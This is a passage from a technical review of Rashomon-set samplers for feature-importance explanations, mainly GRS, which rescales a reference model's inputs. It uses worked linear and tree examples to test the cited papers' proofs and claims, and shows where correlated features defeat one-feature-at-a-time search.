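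They compared the full rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. A value of 0.7 means that about 85% of feature pairs are in the same order in both rankings. They compared the five most important features with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both top-five lists divided by the number in either.

| Agreement with the best 10,000 trees | Best tree alone | Best 100 trees |
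|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ of at least 0.7 | 5 of 29 datasets | 17 of 29 datasets |
| Jaccard index of at least 0.8 | 19 of 29 datasets | 26 of 29 datasets |

Agreement improved considerably from 1 tree to 100. On COMPAS, for example, τ rose from 0.42 to 0.88. But with 100 trees, τ was still below 0.7 on 12 of the 29 datasets, and on a few the agreement got slightly worse. On *HTRU2*, which has 57 features, τ was only 0.21 even though the top five features matched completely. The disagreement was about the order of the less important features, which may matter little.

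The Jaccard figures look mislabelled. Two lists of five that share four features have six distinct features in total, so their Jaccard index is 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67, and the only higher value possible is 1. Yet 0.8 appears often in the results, and every value is a multiple of 0.2. Arslan and colleagues probably reported the share of the top five features that the lists have in common. If so, the best 100 trees and the best 10,000 agreed on at least four of the top five features in 26 datasets. That is still a good result, though a true Jaccard index of 0.8 or more would require all five to match.

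The tolerance needed to meet the standard of 10,000 trees also varies by dataset. With the full data and the same depth and leaf penalty, it is 5% on *tic-tac-toe* and 43% on *monk1*. Many analysts would not call a tree near-optimal if its score were 43% worse than the best.

More importantly for implementation sparsity, this experiment gives each feature one score for the whole list of trees rather than giving each tree its own attributions, so it cannot show whether 100 trees reproduce the range of explanations found among 10,000. SORTeD also picks the 100 best trees, not the 100 most different ones, and some of them may be duplicates. The trees that rely most or least on a feature may have losses close to the limit, so a list ordered from best to worst would reach them last.

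## Standing in for other models by changing the inputs of one model

SORTeD and TreeFARMS assemble their models from subtrees, which works only for trees. GRS, the sampler that Li, Barnard and Deng built on their two requirements, has to work with a reference model whose inner structure may be unknown. It therefore leaves that model alone and changes the inputs. Li and colleagues place a transformation m, called a mask, in front of the reference model and count the pair as a new model:

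new model(x) = f_ref(m(x))

Proposition 5 of the 2024 preprint describes the whole Rashomon set in this way. If X is the data table, with n rows and p features, and Z = m(X) is the transformed table, then

R(ε) = { Z in ℝⁿˣᵖ : L(f_ref(Z), y) ≤ L(f_ref(X), y) + ε }

A set of models has become a set of altered tables, all fed to the same model.

### Multiplying a feature by a number

The simplest mask multiplies each feature by its own number. In a linear model, this has the same effect as changing the coefficients. For example, if f_ref(x) = 2x1 + x2 and the mask multiplies x1 by 0.9, then

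f_ref(0.9·x1, x2) = 2(0.9·x1) + x2 = 1.8·x1 + x2

Let x1 and x2 be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let y equal 2x1 + x2 plus noise with variance 0.5. In the model 2x1 + x2, a mask that multiplies x1 by 0.9 has the same effect as shrinking the coefficient of x1 by a tenth. The mask raises the mean squared error from 0.5 to 0.54 and lowers the permutation importance of x1 from 8 to 7.2. If the error may rise by up to 10%, the multiplier can be anything from about 0.89 to 1.11, so the importance of x1 ranges from 7.1 to 8.9.

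These figures depend on where the feature's zero lies. If x1 had a mean of 10, multiplying it by 0.9 would also lower the average prediction by 2, and the loss would rise to 4.54. Raising the model's intercept would correct this, but a mask that only multiplies the inputs can't change the intercept. Centring the features first avoids the problem.

In a decision tree, multiplying a feature has the effect of moving its thresholds. If a tree splits on "income above 30,000" and the mask multiplies income by 0.9, the threshold becomes about 33,333. The order of the splits stays the same. With yes-or-no features coded as 1 and 0, like those in the COMPAS data, a tree that splits at 0.5 gives the same predictions for every multiplier above 0.5. At 0.5 or below, the tree treats every "yes" as a "no". A multiplier can therefore switch such a feature off, but it cannot make the tree rely on the feature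 slightly less.

### The variance tolerance factor

This method comes from earlier work on neural networks. In *Variance Tolerance Factors For Interpreting All Neural Networks*, Li and Barnard (2022) trained a network, froze its weights, and put a mask layer in front of it with one multiplier per feature. They set the multipliers to random values between −0.05 and 0.05, so that no feature contributed much at the start, then trained only the multipliers until the loss returned to the level of the original network. They repeated this from new random values, 250 times in their first two tests, to get a collection of masks with about the same loss.

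If a multiplier keeps returning to about 1, the network seems to tolerate little change in that feature. In its simplified form, the variance tolerance factor is the distance from 1:

VTF = | multiplier − 1 |

A low VTF marks an important feature. By default, Li and Barnard discard features with a VTF above 1, although they allow other cut-offs. If the frozen network ignores a feature, that feature's multiplier has no effect on the loss and stays near its random starting value. The feature's VTF then ends up close to 1, so whether it is discarded can depend on chance.

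They also rank features in two other ways. One divides a feature's average multiplier by both its average VTF and the spread of its multipliers across runs. The other assumes that the features' contributions add up to a fixed total and treats each run as an equation in those contributions, so it needs at least as many runs as features.

Dropping the features that the method ranked as unimportant reduced performance only slightly. A linear regression on Boston house prices, with 13 features, had a mean squared error of 3.4003 before selection and 3.4014 after. Recursive feature elimination, a slower standard method, gave 3.4097. On a breast cancer dataset, recursive feature elimination did slightly better, with a loss of 0.0834 compared with 0.0866 for this method. The accuracy of a network that told handwritten 3s from 8s fell from 100% to 99.76%. In a test on the toxicity of 1,793 aromatic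 compounds, the method identified atoms such as fluorine, bromine and iodine as important, which is consistent with many halogenated compounds being toxic.

These tests support the method for finding features that a network can do without. They don't support the phrase "all neural networks" in the title, because every mask in a collection is applied to the inputs of the same frozen network. On a dataset of gold nanoparticles, the ranking differed from one that earlier research obtained with an ensemble of trees. Li and Barnard expected this because different models trained on the same task lead to different rankings.

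### Masks for pairs of features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, used masks to study interactions. GRS later used their feature interaction score for pairs. They start with every multiplier at 1 and move one feature's multiplier up and down until the loss reaches its limit. They then combine the single-feature masks into masks for pairs, so one search per feature is enough for all the pairs.

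For a network with sigmoid units, which squash a weighted sum u into a number between 0 and 1, they also derive a condition on the mask. It is easiest to follow for one unit and one row of data. Write σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵘ) for the prediction. A multiplier m changes it by at most ε if

ln[ (σ(u) − ε) ÷ (1 − σ(u) + ε) ] ≤ m·u ≤ ln[ (σ(u) + ε) ÷ (1 − σ(u) − ε) ]

With u = 1 and ε = 0.05, m can range from 0.76 to 1.27. The paper states the condition for averages over the data and replaces the usual loss with the average signed error. Overestimates can then cancel underestimates, so the condition is safe only if the model always errs in the same direction.

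Combining two valid masks can give an invalid one. The paper's example is y = x1 + x2 + x1·x2 with a tolerance of 0.1. Multiplying x1 by 0.95 or 1.05 raises the squared error by 0.01, and multiplying x2 by 0.85 or 1.15 raises it by 0.09. Together these use up the tolerance exactly. At the point x1 = x2 = 1, which reproduces both figures, the correct prediction is 3 and the combined masks give:

| Multiplier of x1 | Multiplier of x2 | Prediction | Rise in squared error |
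|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 2.61 | 0.154 |
| 0.95 | 1.15 | 3.19 | 0.037 |
| 1.05 | 0.85 | 2.79 | 0.043 |
| 1.05 | 1.15 | 3.41 | 0.166 |

Two of the four combinations exceed the tolerance. The paper attributes such departures to interaction between the features, but correlation can also cause them. If y = x1 + x2 and the features rise and fall together, shrinking both produces errors in the same direction, so the squared error rises by more than the sum of the increases from shrinking each alone. The interaction score can also reflect correlation. In the copied-feature example, the model that uses half of each copy is linear, so its features do not interact in the ordinary sense, yet the pair has a score of 1.

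On four artificial functions with known interactions, the score separated interacting pairs from the others perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0 (0.5 would be chance). Li and colleagues also tested a neural network trained on data from one of these functions, which predicted accurately but recovered the true interactions with an AUC of only 0.56. By masking the network's inputs, they found models in which the missed interactions were strong enough to detect. But they report that the range of scores for each pair crossed the detection threshold, and the four pairs they plot include one with no true interaction. A range that crosses the threshold is therefore weak evidence that an interaction is real.

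They also compared mask search with VIC, the sampler for logistic regression, on records of 7,214 defendants in the COMPAS data, using the same logistic model and a tolerance of 0.05. These are the ranges of single-feature importance, as ratios:

| Feature | Mask search | VIC | Do the ranges overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.072–1.141 | 0.987–1.060 | no |
| Race | 0.919–1.007 | 0.994–1.037 | yes |
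| Prior offences | 1.123–1.372 | 0.988–1.116 | no |
| Gender | 0.900–0.986 | 0.989–1.032 | no |
| Juvenile record | 1.278–1.390 | 0.992–1.097 | no |
| Current charge | 1.004–1.095 | 0.990–1.021 | yes |

The mask search gave the wider range for every feature except age, but the widths are hard to compare. The two ranges do not overlap for four of the six features, even though two samplers that explore outwards from the same model should both find importances close to that model's own. The two calculations probably differed in something besides the sampler, perhaps the data or the way of measuring importance.

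The practical advantage of masks is clearer in the paper's image experiment, where they let the researchers study how a large pre-trained image classifier used combinations of features without retraining it. The researchers divided a photograph of a dog and a cat into segments and treated each segment as a feature. The dog's forehead mattered most on its own, but it was not part of any of the five strongest interactions for predicting a dog.

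### Adding a layer to the output

Li and colleagues also describe placing the mask after the reference model, as an added layer that transforms its output. In one version, the layer adds a separate constant to each component of the output without scaling it. They consider this approach useful for studying individual predictions, but their paper focuses on features.

The linear example shows why an extra layer on the outputs works less well for studying features. Multiplying the output of 2x1 + x2 by 0.9 gives 1.8x1 + 0.9x2, so x1 still has twice the weight of x2. Adding a constant changes neither coefficient. In a classifier with several outputs, the extra layer can change which class scores highest in a borderline case, so it can reveal conflicting decisions about a person. It cannot distinguish between two people to whom the reference model gives identical outputs.

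### Features that the reference model ignores

A multiplier can strengthen or weaken the reference model's use of a feature, but it can't make the model use a feature it doesn't already use. In the copied-feature example, f_ref(x) = x1, so the coefficient of x2 is zero and stays zero under any multiplier. Rescaling the inputs therefore can't produce the model that uses x2, even though that model has exactly the same loss.

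With a tolerance of 10%, the multiplier of x1 can run from 0.78 to 1.22. The resulting ranges are badly misleading:

| Feature | Range from rescaling f_ref(x) = x1 | Range over all linear models with non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.55–2.45 | 0–2.45 |
| x2 | 0–0 | 0–2.45 |

An analyst would conclude that every good model needs x1 and that none uses x2. A reference model that uses half of each copy avoids this error, because multiplying x1 by 2 and x2 by 0 gives the model that uses only x1, and swapping the multipliers gives the model that uses only x2. The risk of error is greatest with models designed to use few features, such as small decision trees. Neural networks usually give every input some weight, but if that weight is tiny, the multiplier needed to make the feature matter may be so large that the network receives inputs far outside its training data.

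A more flexible mask could mix features, for example by replacing x1 with the value of x2, so that f_ref returns x2. If m can be any function of a row, the reference model can stand in for any model whose predictions it can produce from some input. A linear model with at least one non-zero coefficient can produce every number, so the right mask could turn it into any regression model. But the mask would then have to encode that other model, and finding it would be as hard as searching through every possible model. By contrast, a tree with eight leaves can produce at most eight different predictions, whatever the mask.

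The interaction paper offers a logical proof that masks can replace every model in the Rashomon set, but it concludes only that, for each such model, some mask gives the reference model about the same loss. If the reference is the best model and "about the same" means within the tolerance, a mask that changes nothing satisfies this conclusion. Equal loss also doesn't guarantee equal explanations.

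### When each row can change separately

Proposition 5 has a second difficulty. The notation Z = m(X) suggests a rule that applies to every row, but the formula admits any table of numbers with n rows and p columns. Here is a small case with f_ref(x) = x1:

| Row | x1 | y | Altered x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The altered column is a copy of the labels, so the loss is zero and the table belongs to the set. But the table doesn't correspond to any model, because rows 1 and 2 have the same input and different altered values, which no function of x1 could produce. It also can't be used to predict y for a new row with x1 = 1.5, because the alteration used labels, which a new row doesn't have.

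The preprint switches between the two readings. Its Lemma 14 lets Z be any table and assumes that the original data have the lowest loss of any table. This assumption is false in the example, where the altered column has a lower loss, and it will usually be false when the reference model makes errors that different inputs could correct. Theorem 15, which connects the Rashomon set to the ε-subgradients that give GRS its mathematical basis, follows from this lemma.

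A later formula multiplies each feature by a number τ and then adds a separate shift ζ to each row. When Li and colleagues calculate importance, the multipliers define the model and the shifts represent shuffling, which makes sense. But they state the optimisation problem as a search over both the multipliers and the shifts, and shifts alone can turn a column into any other column.

The sampling algorithm seems to use only multipliers. It changes one feature at a time, in a direction set by that feature's own column. Adding λ times a column to itself multiplies the column by 1 + λ, a rule that also works on a new row. The preprint's proof that no two sampled models have the same attributions also treats each step as a rescaling. On this reading, GRS returns genuine models, but only from the restricted family that cannot use a feature the reference model does not use.

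### Can one neural network represent every model?

To justify Proposition 5, the preprint argues that neural networks can represent or approximate all machine learning models. It cites work on decision trees, support vector machines (classifiers that separate classes with a wide margin) and k-means clustering. The general idea is reasonable. For instance, a unit that switches from 0 to 1 at a threshold can represent a tree's split, and further units can combine the splits into leaves. The preprint acknowledges that the approximation may become more complex but does not discuss this further.

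This claim is not enough to establish the proposition. It allows a different network, with its own size and weights, to imitate each model, whereas the proposition requires a single fixed network that can imitate all of them when only its inputs change. For example, the models x1 and x2 are both very simple networks, but rescaling the inputs cannot turn one into the other.

An approximation must also be accurate on the rows that shuffling creates. A network that matches a tree on every row of the data may still differ from it on those shuffled rows, as the copied-feature models do, and so give different importances.

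In the 2026 abstract, Li and colleagues describe their sampler as agnostic to model class. This is accurate in that the sampler accepts any model, since multiplying a model's inputs doesn't require knowing how the model works. But the sample does not necessarily cover every class. A masked random forest is still the same forest, and its range of explanations may omit those of a good linear model. *CASHomon Sets* more directly searches several model classes, using an active-learning algorithm to choose which candidates to evaluate.

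An analyst who wants to keep the convenience of masks can start from several reference models that rely on different features, judge all the results against one loss limit, and pool them. In the copied-feature example, starting from one model that uses x1 and another that uses x2 would recover the full range for each feature. But the analyst first has to find both models, which is part of what a sampler is for.

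## Searching feature by feature up to the loss limit

GRS starts from a reference model and rescales one input feature at a time until the loss reaches its limit. Li and colleagues base this search on the ε-subgradient, a concept from optimisation theory. They claim that the search never tries an invalid model, never returns two models with the same attributions, and finds a feature's highest and lowest importance by rescaling that feature alone.

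### From slopes to ε-subgradients

A convex function is shaped like a bowl, and a line that touches it at one point stays on or below it everywhere else. Where the function has a corner, many lines do this. The function |x| has no single slope at zero, but any line through the corner with a slope between −1 and 1 stays on or below it. Mathematicians call these slopes subgradients. A number g is a subgradient of h at x if

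h(z) ≥ h(x) + g·(z − x) for every z

For an ε-subgradient, the line may pass a distance ε below the function at x:

h(z) ≥ h(x) + g·(z − x) − ε for every z

Lowering the line lets it tilt without crossing the curve. At the minimum of h(x) = x², the only subgradient is 0, but with ε = 0.01 every slope from −0.2 to 0.2 is an ε-subgradient. When x is a list of numbers, g is a list of the same length, and g·(z − x) is found by multiplying matching entries of g and z − x and adding the results.

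Setting g to zero links ε-subgradients to Rashomon sets. The condition becomes h(x) ≤ h(z) + ε for every z, so zero is an ε-subgradient at x exactly when h(x) is within ε of the lowest value of h. This equivalence, Proposition 19 in Li and colleagues' 2024 preprint, holds for any function, bowl-shaped or not, because the condition only restates what being within ε of the minimum means. If h is the loss as a function of the multipliers, and no rescaling has a lower loss than the reference, then exactly the multipliers that satisfy the condition keep the model in the Rashomon set.

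The preprint's Theorem 16 goes further and claims that the ε-subgradients at the reference characterise the sampled Rashomon set. This is harder to defend, because ε-subgradients are slopes and the models are multipliers. Suppose the loss rises by 4d² when a multiplier moves a distance d from 1, and the tolerance is 0.1. The multiplier can then move 0.158 in either direction. The ε-subgradients at the reference run from −1.265 to 1.265, which are also the slopes of the loss at the two ends of that interval. This match depends on the loss being quadratic. If the loss rose by d⁴ instead, the ε-subgradients would match the slopes on only the inner 76% of the valid interval.

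Without convexity, the slopes can miss valid and invalid regions altogether. Suppose the reference model is f_ref(x) = x² and it predicts as well as possible. A multiplier m turns it into m²x², so m = 1 and m = −1 give the same predictions and both minimise the loss. At m = 0, the model predicts zero for every row and the loss is high, so the loss curve has two dips with a hump between them. Any straight line that stays below the two dips also stays below the hump, so the ε-subgradients don't reflect the hump. A neural network's loss can have many such humps, but squared error for a linear model and log-loss for logistic regression have none.

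The inequality in Theorem 15 also doesn't fit a loss near its minimum. Li and colleagues print it with "≤" and "+ ε", the form for a concave (dome-shaped) function, and then propose to negate the function. But if the loss rises by 4d² over a step d from its minimum, no slope g satisfies 4d² ≤ g·d + 0.1 for every d, because the left side eventually outgrows the right.

The search only has to change an input, measure the loss and compare it with the limit, so it doesn't depend on any of this.

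### The steps of the search

In the preprint, Li and colleagues describe GRS in five steps:

1. Put the reference model in the sample and set the current ε to zero.
2. Choose a feature and use its column of values as the direction of search.
3. Find a step size λ that raises the loss by more than the current ε.
4. Add λ times the column to itself, which multiplies the feature by 1 + λ, and record the resulting model.
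5. Multiply the current ε by a constant γ and return to step 3, stopping when ε reaches the tolerance.

The sampler does this for every feature. The idea is to record models at several levels of loss between the reference and the limit.

As printed, the schedule sets ε₀ = 0 and εᵢ = γεᵢ₋₁, so every ε is zero. The obvious fix is to choose a small positive ε₀ and a γ above 1. Li and colleagues submitted the only version listed in the preprint's history on 26 July 2024. In the abstract of their 2026 conference paper, they still call the sampler ε-subgradient-based but give no schedule.

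Step 3 has a similar problem. The printed condition requires the lowest loss along the chosen direction to exceed the starting loss by more than ε. A continuous loss can't meet this condition, since a tiny step leaves the loss almost unchanged. Using the lowest loss makes more sense in the 1973 method of Bertsekas and Mitter, from which the preprint borrows, because that method is meant to reduce a function, while GRS needs a particular step that raises the loss.

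The step size must also be positive, so moving along a feature's own column can only enlarge the multiplier. To find models that rely less on the feature, the search must use the negative of the column as well. Li and colleagues searched in both directions in their earlier paper on feature interactions, and GRS presumably does too.

Li and colleagues' proof that the search converges to the loss limit, in an appendix to the preprint, contains an error. They argue that a sum of terms, each a step size times a squared length, converges to zero as the search continues. The sum can only grow, so it can't converge to zero once the search has taken a step. A simpler argument works in most cases. If the loss changes continuously along a direction and eventually exceeds the limit, it must equal the limit at some point, and repeatedly halving the step will find that point.

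If the reference model ignores a feature, the loss never rises in that feature's direction, so the search needs a maximum step size to make it stop. A decision tree's loss changes in jumps, so it may go straight from well inside the tolerance to well outside it.

### A linear example

Let x1 and x2 be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

y = 2·x1 + x2 + noise

where the noise has variance 1. The reference model is 2·x1 + x2, so its mean squared error is 1. With an added tolerance of 0.1, models with an error of up to 1.1 are valid.

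A masked model has the form a·x1 + b·x2, where a is 2 times the multiplier of x1 and b is the multiplier of x2. Its loss exceeds the reference's by

(a − 2)² + (b − 1)²

If only the multiplier of x1 changes, a can differ from 2 by at most √0.1 ≈ 0.316, so the multiplier can range from 0.842 to 1.158.

Shuffling x1 replaces it with an independent value x1′, and the model's error becomes 2·x1 − a·x1′ + (1 − b)·x2 + noise. The coefficient of x1 in the error was 2 − a before the shuffle. The shuffle therefore raises the variance of the error by

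4 + a² − (2 − a)² = 4a

The permutation importance of x1 is 4a, or 8 for the reference. By the same calculation, the importance of x2 is 2b, or 2 for the reference. Here is what the search records if ε starts at 0.0125 and doubles each time, with every rise measured from the reference:

| Rise in loss | Multipliers of x1 | Importance of x1 | Multipliers of x2 | Importance of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
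| 0.0125 | 0.944 and 1.056 | 7.55 and 8.45 | 0.888 and 1.112 | 1.78 and 2.22 |
| 0.025 | 0.921 and 1.079 | 7.37 and 8.63 | 0.842 and 1.158 | 1.68 and 2.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.888 and 1.112 | 7.11 and 8.89 | 0.776 and 1.224 | 1.55 and 2.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.842 and 1.158 | 6.74 and 9.26 | 0.684 and 1.316 | 1.37 and 2.63 |

The sample's 17 models are the reference and four in each direction for each feature. The importance of x1 runs from 6.74 to 9.26 and that of x2 from 1.37 to 2.63, so the functional explanation range (FER) is 2.53 + 1.26 = 3.79 over single features.

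In this example, GRS finds the true ranges for all linear models in x1 and x2. Changing both features at once doesn't widen these ranges, because any loss added by changing x2 leaves less room for changing x1. An analyst could correctly conclude that every good linear model relies more on x1 than on x2.

In this example, the importance changes in proportion to the multiplier, but the loss rises with the square of the change. Doubling the width of the range therefore requires four times the tolerance.

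The search assumes that the loss rises in every direction from the reference, which is false if some rescaling would improve the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a falling loss means the reference needs further training. Ridge regression could easily produce such a reference because it deliberately shrinks coefficients. If the reference were 1.8·x1 + x2, its loss would be 1.04 and the limit 1.14. Scaling up x1 would lower the loss at first, and the loss would return to 1.04 only when the coefficient reached 2.2. A search for rising losses would skip the better models between 1.8 and 2.2. It would still reach the ends of the valid interval, where the importance of x1 is 6.50 and 9.50.

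### Does the search avoid invalid models?

Li and colleagues state that GRS has a search efficiency ratio (SER) of 1, citing Proposition 19. That proposition describes which models are valid, but the sampler can't use it to locate the limit before measuring the loss. The analyst can calculate the right step in advance for a linear model, as in the example, but with a black box the sampler has to try a step and measure the loss.

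The search algorithm in the earlier interaction paper makes the cost visible. Li and colleagues change each multiplier by a fixed amount at a time. When a change would push the loss past the limit, the algorithm rejects it and cuts the step to a tenth. It stops after the fifth rejection. Here is an upward search for x1 in the linear example, starting with steps of 0.1:

| Step | Accepted multipliers | Number accepted | Rejected multiplier |
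|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.11 to 1.15 | 5 | 1.16 |
| 0.001 | 1.151 to 1.158 | 8 | 1.159 |
| 0.0001 | 1.1581 | 1 | 1.1582 |
| 0.00001 | 1.15811 | 1 | 1.15812 |

The algorithm tried 21 models and accepted 16, an SER of 0.76. If GRS finds its steps in a similar way, it can have an SER of 1 only if the count leaves out the rejected models, which SER is meant to include.

The last three rows also show that the extra precision makes little difference. Ten of the 16 accepted models have multipliers between 1.151 and 1.15811, and the importance of x1 among them varies only from 9.21 to 9.26. Stopping at the first rejection would give one invalid model per direction, but the step size would then determine how close the search gets to the limit. Smaller steps would bring it closer and raise the SER, but would also produce more near-duplicates. For a sampler meant to return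 a small, varied set, it seems reasonable to generate a few rejected models in order to find the limit in fewer steps.

A second difficulty is that Li and colleagues, in step 4 of the printed algorithm, limit the rise in loss from one recorded model to the next, whereas the Rashomon set limits the total rise from the reference. Suppose each model's loss is higher than the previous one's by the current ε, with the schedule from the example. The total rise is then 0.0125 after the first step, 0.0375 after the second, 0.0875 after the third and 0.1875 after the fourth. The last model in each direction exceeds the tolerance of 0.1, although no single step does, so only 13 of the 17 models belong to the Rashomon set. Comparing every model with the reference fixes this, and any careful implementation would do so.

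### Does every model have different attributions?

Under Theorem 24 of the preprint, any two different models in the sample differ on at least one attribution. To prove this, Li and colleagues treat shuffling a column as adding a shift to each of its values. They approximate the resulting rise in loss by multiplying each shift by the slope of the loss at that value and adding up the products.

A first-order approximation of this kind works for small changes along a nearly straight curve. Shuffling makes large changes, and near the minimum the loss is mostly curvature. In the linear example with b = 1, the exact importance of x1 splits into two parts:

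4a = 2a(2 − a) + 2a²

The first part comes from the slope and the second from the curvature. For the reference model, a is 2, so the slope part is zero and the curvature part is 8. The approximation therefore gives zero importance to the most important feature.

The next step in the proof doesn't follow. Li and colleagues subtract one model's approximate importance from another's and conclude that the difference can be zero only if every shift is zero, which would require a constant feature. But the difference is a sum of products, so it can also be zero when positive and negative terms cancel.

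The conclusion still holds for the linear example. The importance scores 4a and 2b determine both coefficients, so different models always have different scores. It fails for a model that multiplies two features. Suppose the reference is f_ref(x) = x1·x2. Then

f_ref(1.1·x1, x2) = 1.1·x1·x2 = f_ref(x1, 1.1·x2)

Moving x1 and moving x2 produce exactly the same model, with the same loss and the same attributions for every feature and pair. A sampler that searches the two directions separately would record each model twice.

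Functional sparsity is meant to keep duplicates like these out of the sample, but this search lets them in. One could reply that the theorem still holds as worded, because it concerns different models and these are the same model, but the duplicates would remain in the sample. Requiring a minimum distance between attributions would remove them.

### When features are correlated

According to Theorem 25, a feature's highest and lowest importance occur when the search moves that feature. This claim matters most to an analyst, because it is the only reason to treat the ends of a one-feature search as the ends of the feature's importance range. In the proof, Li and colleagues assume that a feature's importance changes only when the search moves along that feature's direction. This was true in the linear example, where the importance of x1 was 4a whatever the value of b, but only because the two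 features were independent.

The following counterexample is a new calculation and does not come from the preprint. Keep the same outcome, reference model and tolerance, but let x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9. The rise in loss becomes

(a − 2)² + (b − 1)² + 1.8(a − 2)(b − 1)

and the importance of x1 becomes

2a(2 + 0.9(1 − b))

The importance of x1 now depends on b. When b falls, the model underuses x2, and x1 partly compensates because the two features rise and fall together. Shuffling x1 then increases the loss more.

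Moving x1 alone gives the same range for the importance of x1 as before, from 6.74 to 9.26. Moving x2 alone gives a range almost as wide, from 6.86 to 9.14, although the proof assumes that moving x2 leaves the importance of x1 unchanged.

Moving a and b in opposite directions has a much larger effect. If a rises from 2 to 2.7 and b falls from 1 to 0.3, the loss rises by 0.49 + 0.49 − 0.882 = 0.098, which is within the tolerance, and the importance of x1 is 14.20. With a = 1.3 and b = 1.7, the loss again rises by 0.098, and the importance is 3.56. The range is therefore at least 10.6 wide, more than four times the width the search finds by moving x1 alone. The exact limits, about 3.53 and 14.27, are only slightly further apart.

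Masks can produce both models. The first mask multiplies x1 by 1.35 and x2 by 0.3, and the second multiplies x1 by 0.65 and x2 by 1.7. GRS misses both models because of the directions it searches, so refining the step size would not help.

The missing models can change the conclusion as well as the width of the range:

| Model | Rise in loss | Importance of x1 | Importance of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
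| Reference: 2·x1 + x2 | 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 2.7·x1 + 0.3·x2 | 0.098 | 14.20 | 0.22 |
| 1.3·x1 + 1.7·x2 | 0.098 | 3.56 | 5.54 |

In every model that a one-feature search would return, x1 is far more important than x2. The last model in the table is also within the tolerance but reverses this ranking, so an analyst who relied on the one-feature search would wrongly conclude that all good models rank x1 above x2. As in the copied-feature example, the models differ only in how they divide importance between the two features. Shuffling x1 and x2 together raises the loss by 17.2 for the reference, 17.3 for the second model and 17.1 for the third.

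The problem also occurs at correlations below 0.9. If the coefficients move by equal amounts in opposite directions until the loss reaches its limit, the range for x1 is 3.8 wide at a correlation of 0.5 and 6.3 wide at 0.75. Moving x1 alone gives a width of 2.5 in both cases.

Yes-or-no features in a dataset often depend strongly on each other because of how they are defined. The COMPAS features that Li and colleagues use include whether a defendant is under 21, under 23, under 26 and under 46. Anyone under 21 is also under the other three ages. Four more features describe the number of prior offences as none, one, two to three, or more than three, so exactly one of them is true for each defendant. A search that moves these features separately is likely to miss models that rely less on one feature and more on another.

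### Moving features together

Moving one feature at a time takes far less computation than searching all combinations. With 12 features, four levels of loss and two directions, a sampler records 97 models, including the reference. Trying every combination of nine multipliers per feature would take about 2.8 × 10¹¹ models.

One option between these extremes is to split the tolerance between two features, as Li and colleagues do in their earlier paper when they combine single-feature masks into pairs. They give, for instance, 30% to one feature and 70% to the other, then find how far each can move alone within its share. Each feature can move up or down, so each split gives four combinations. If the shares change in steps of 10%, a pair needs nine splits and 36 calculations.

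This method would improve only slightly on a one-feature search in the correlated example. If the tolerance is divided equally, each coefficient moves by 0.224. When the coefficients move in opposite directions, most of their effects on the predictions cancel, and the loss rises by only 0.01. They could move much further within the tolerance, but the method stops there because it set the size of each move by testing the features separately. When the coefficients move in the same direction, the loss rises by 0.19, nearly twice the tolerance.

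A better approach is to choose a joint direction and follow it until the combined loss reaches the limit. The simplest joint direction raises one multiplier and lowers the other by the same amount. The results for a correlation of 0.9 are:

| What the search moves | Importance of x1 | Width of range |
|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | 6.74–9.26 | 2.5 |
| x2 alone | 6.86–9.14 | 2.3 |
| Both, with the tolerance divided equally beforehand | 6.39–9.79 | 3.4 |
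| Both multipliers, by equal and opposite amounts, up to the joint limit | 5.16–11.36 | 6.2 |
| Both coefficients, by 0.7 in opposite directions | 3.56–14.20 | 10.6 |

Equal and opposite changes to the multipliers recover more than half of the full range and don't require knowing the model's coefficients. For the 12 COMPAS features, searching all 66 pairs this way would add 132 directions to the original 24, since either multiplier in a pair can be the one that increases. This would still take far less computation than a full grid, and an analyst could reduce it further by searching only the strongly correlated pairs. The search would not find every extreme, because importance can shift among three or more related features in ways that changing only two multipliers cannot reproduce.

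In the preprint, Li and colleagues say the search can handle higher-order attributions "similarly", but they do not specify joint directions. In the 2026 abstract, they promise a small and varied sample but do not mention moving features together. Unless an implementation moves correlated features together, its range for each one describes how much that feature's importance varies while the rest of the reference model stays fixed.

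## Other samplers measured against the two requirements

GRS keeps the reference model and changes its inputs. Other samplers change the model itself, by building new trees, moving coefficients or altering a network's weights. Most of them work for only one kind of model, but several can find the joint changes that a one-feature search misses. In their preprint, Li and colleagues summarise five methods:

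| Method | Model structure | Task | Search efficiency | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeFARMS | Trees | Classification | Yes | First-order |
| VIC | Logistic classifier | Classification | No | First-order |
| GRS | Any | Classification and regression | Yes | Higher-order |
| Random starts | Neural networks | Classification and regression | No | First-order |
| Weight perturbation | Neural networks | Classification and regression | Yes | First-order |

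"Random starts" means training a network repeatedly from different initial weights. "Weight perturbation" means adjusting the weights of a network that is already trained.

The last column describes how researchers have used these methods, not what the methods allow. Permutation importance needs only a model's predictions, so an analyst can score pairs of features on any tree or network that a sampler returns. Li and colleagues report such pair scores for VIC.

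The "yes" for TreeFARMS depends on which model sets the loss limit. Suppose the best tree has a loss of 0.20 and the tolerance is 5%. TreeFARMS returns the trees with a loss of up to 0.21, and its search efficiency ratio (SER) is 1. If a neural network with a loss of 0.19 becomes the reference, the limit drops to 0.1995. Even the best tree exceeds that limit, so the SER falls to 0 although the search is the same.

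This helps explain why some trees failed in the preprint's comparison. The comparison also judged every model by log-loss on test data, whereas TreeFARMS selects trees by their errors on the training data plus a penalty for each leaf.

The table has no column for duplicates, which are half of what implementation sparsity covers. TreeFARMS would do badly on duplicates because it lists trees with identical predictions separately.

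### How TreeFARMS rules out trees

TreeFARMS takes a dataset of yes-or-no features, a leaf penalty and a tolerance. It doesn't need a reference model, because it first runs GOSDT, an algorithm that finds the best sparse tree, and uses that tree's score to set the limit. An analyst could set the limit from another model's score, but TreeFARMS would still return only trees.

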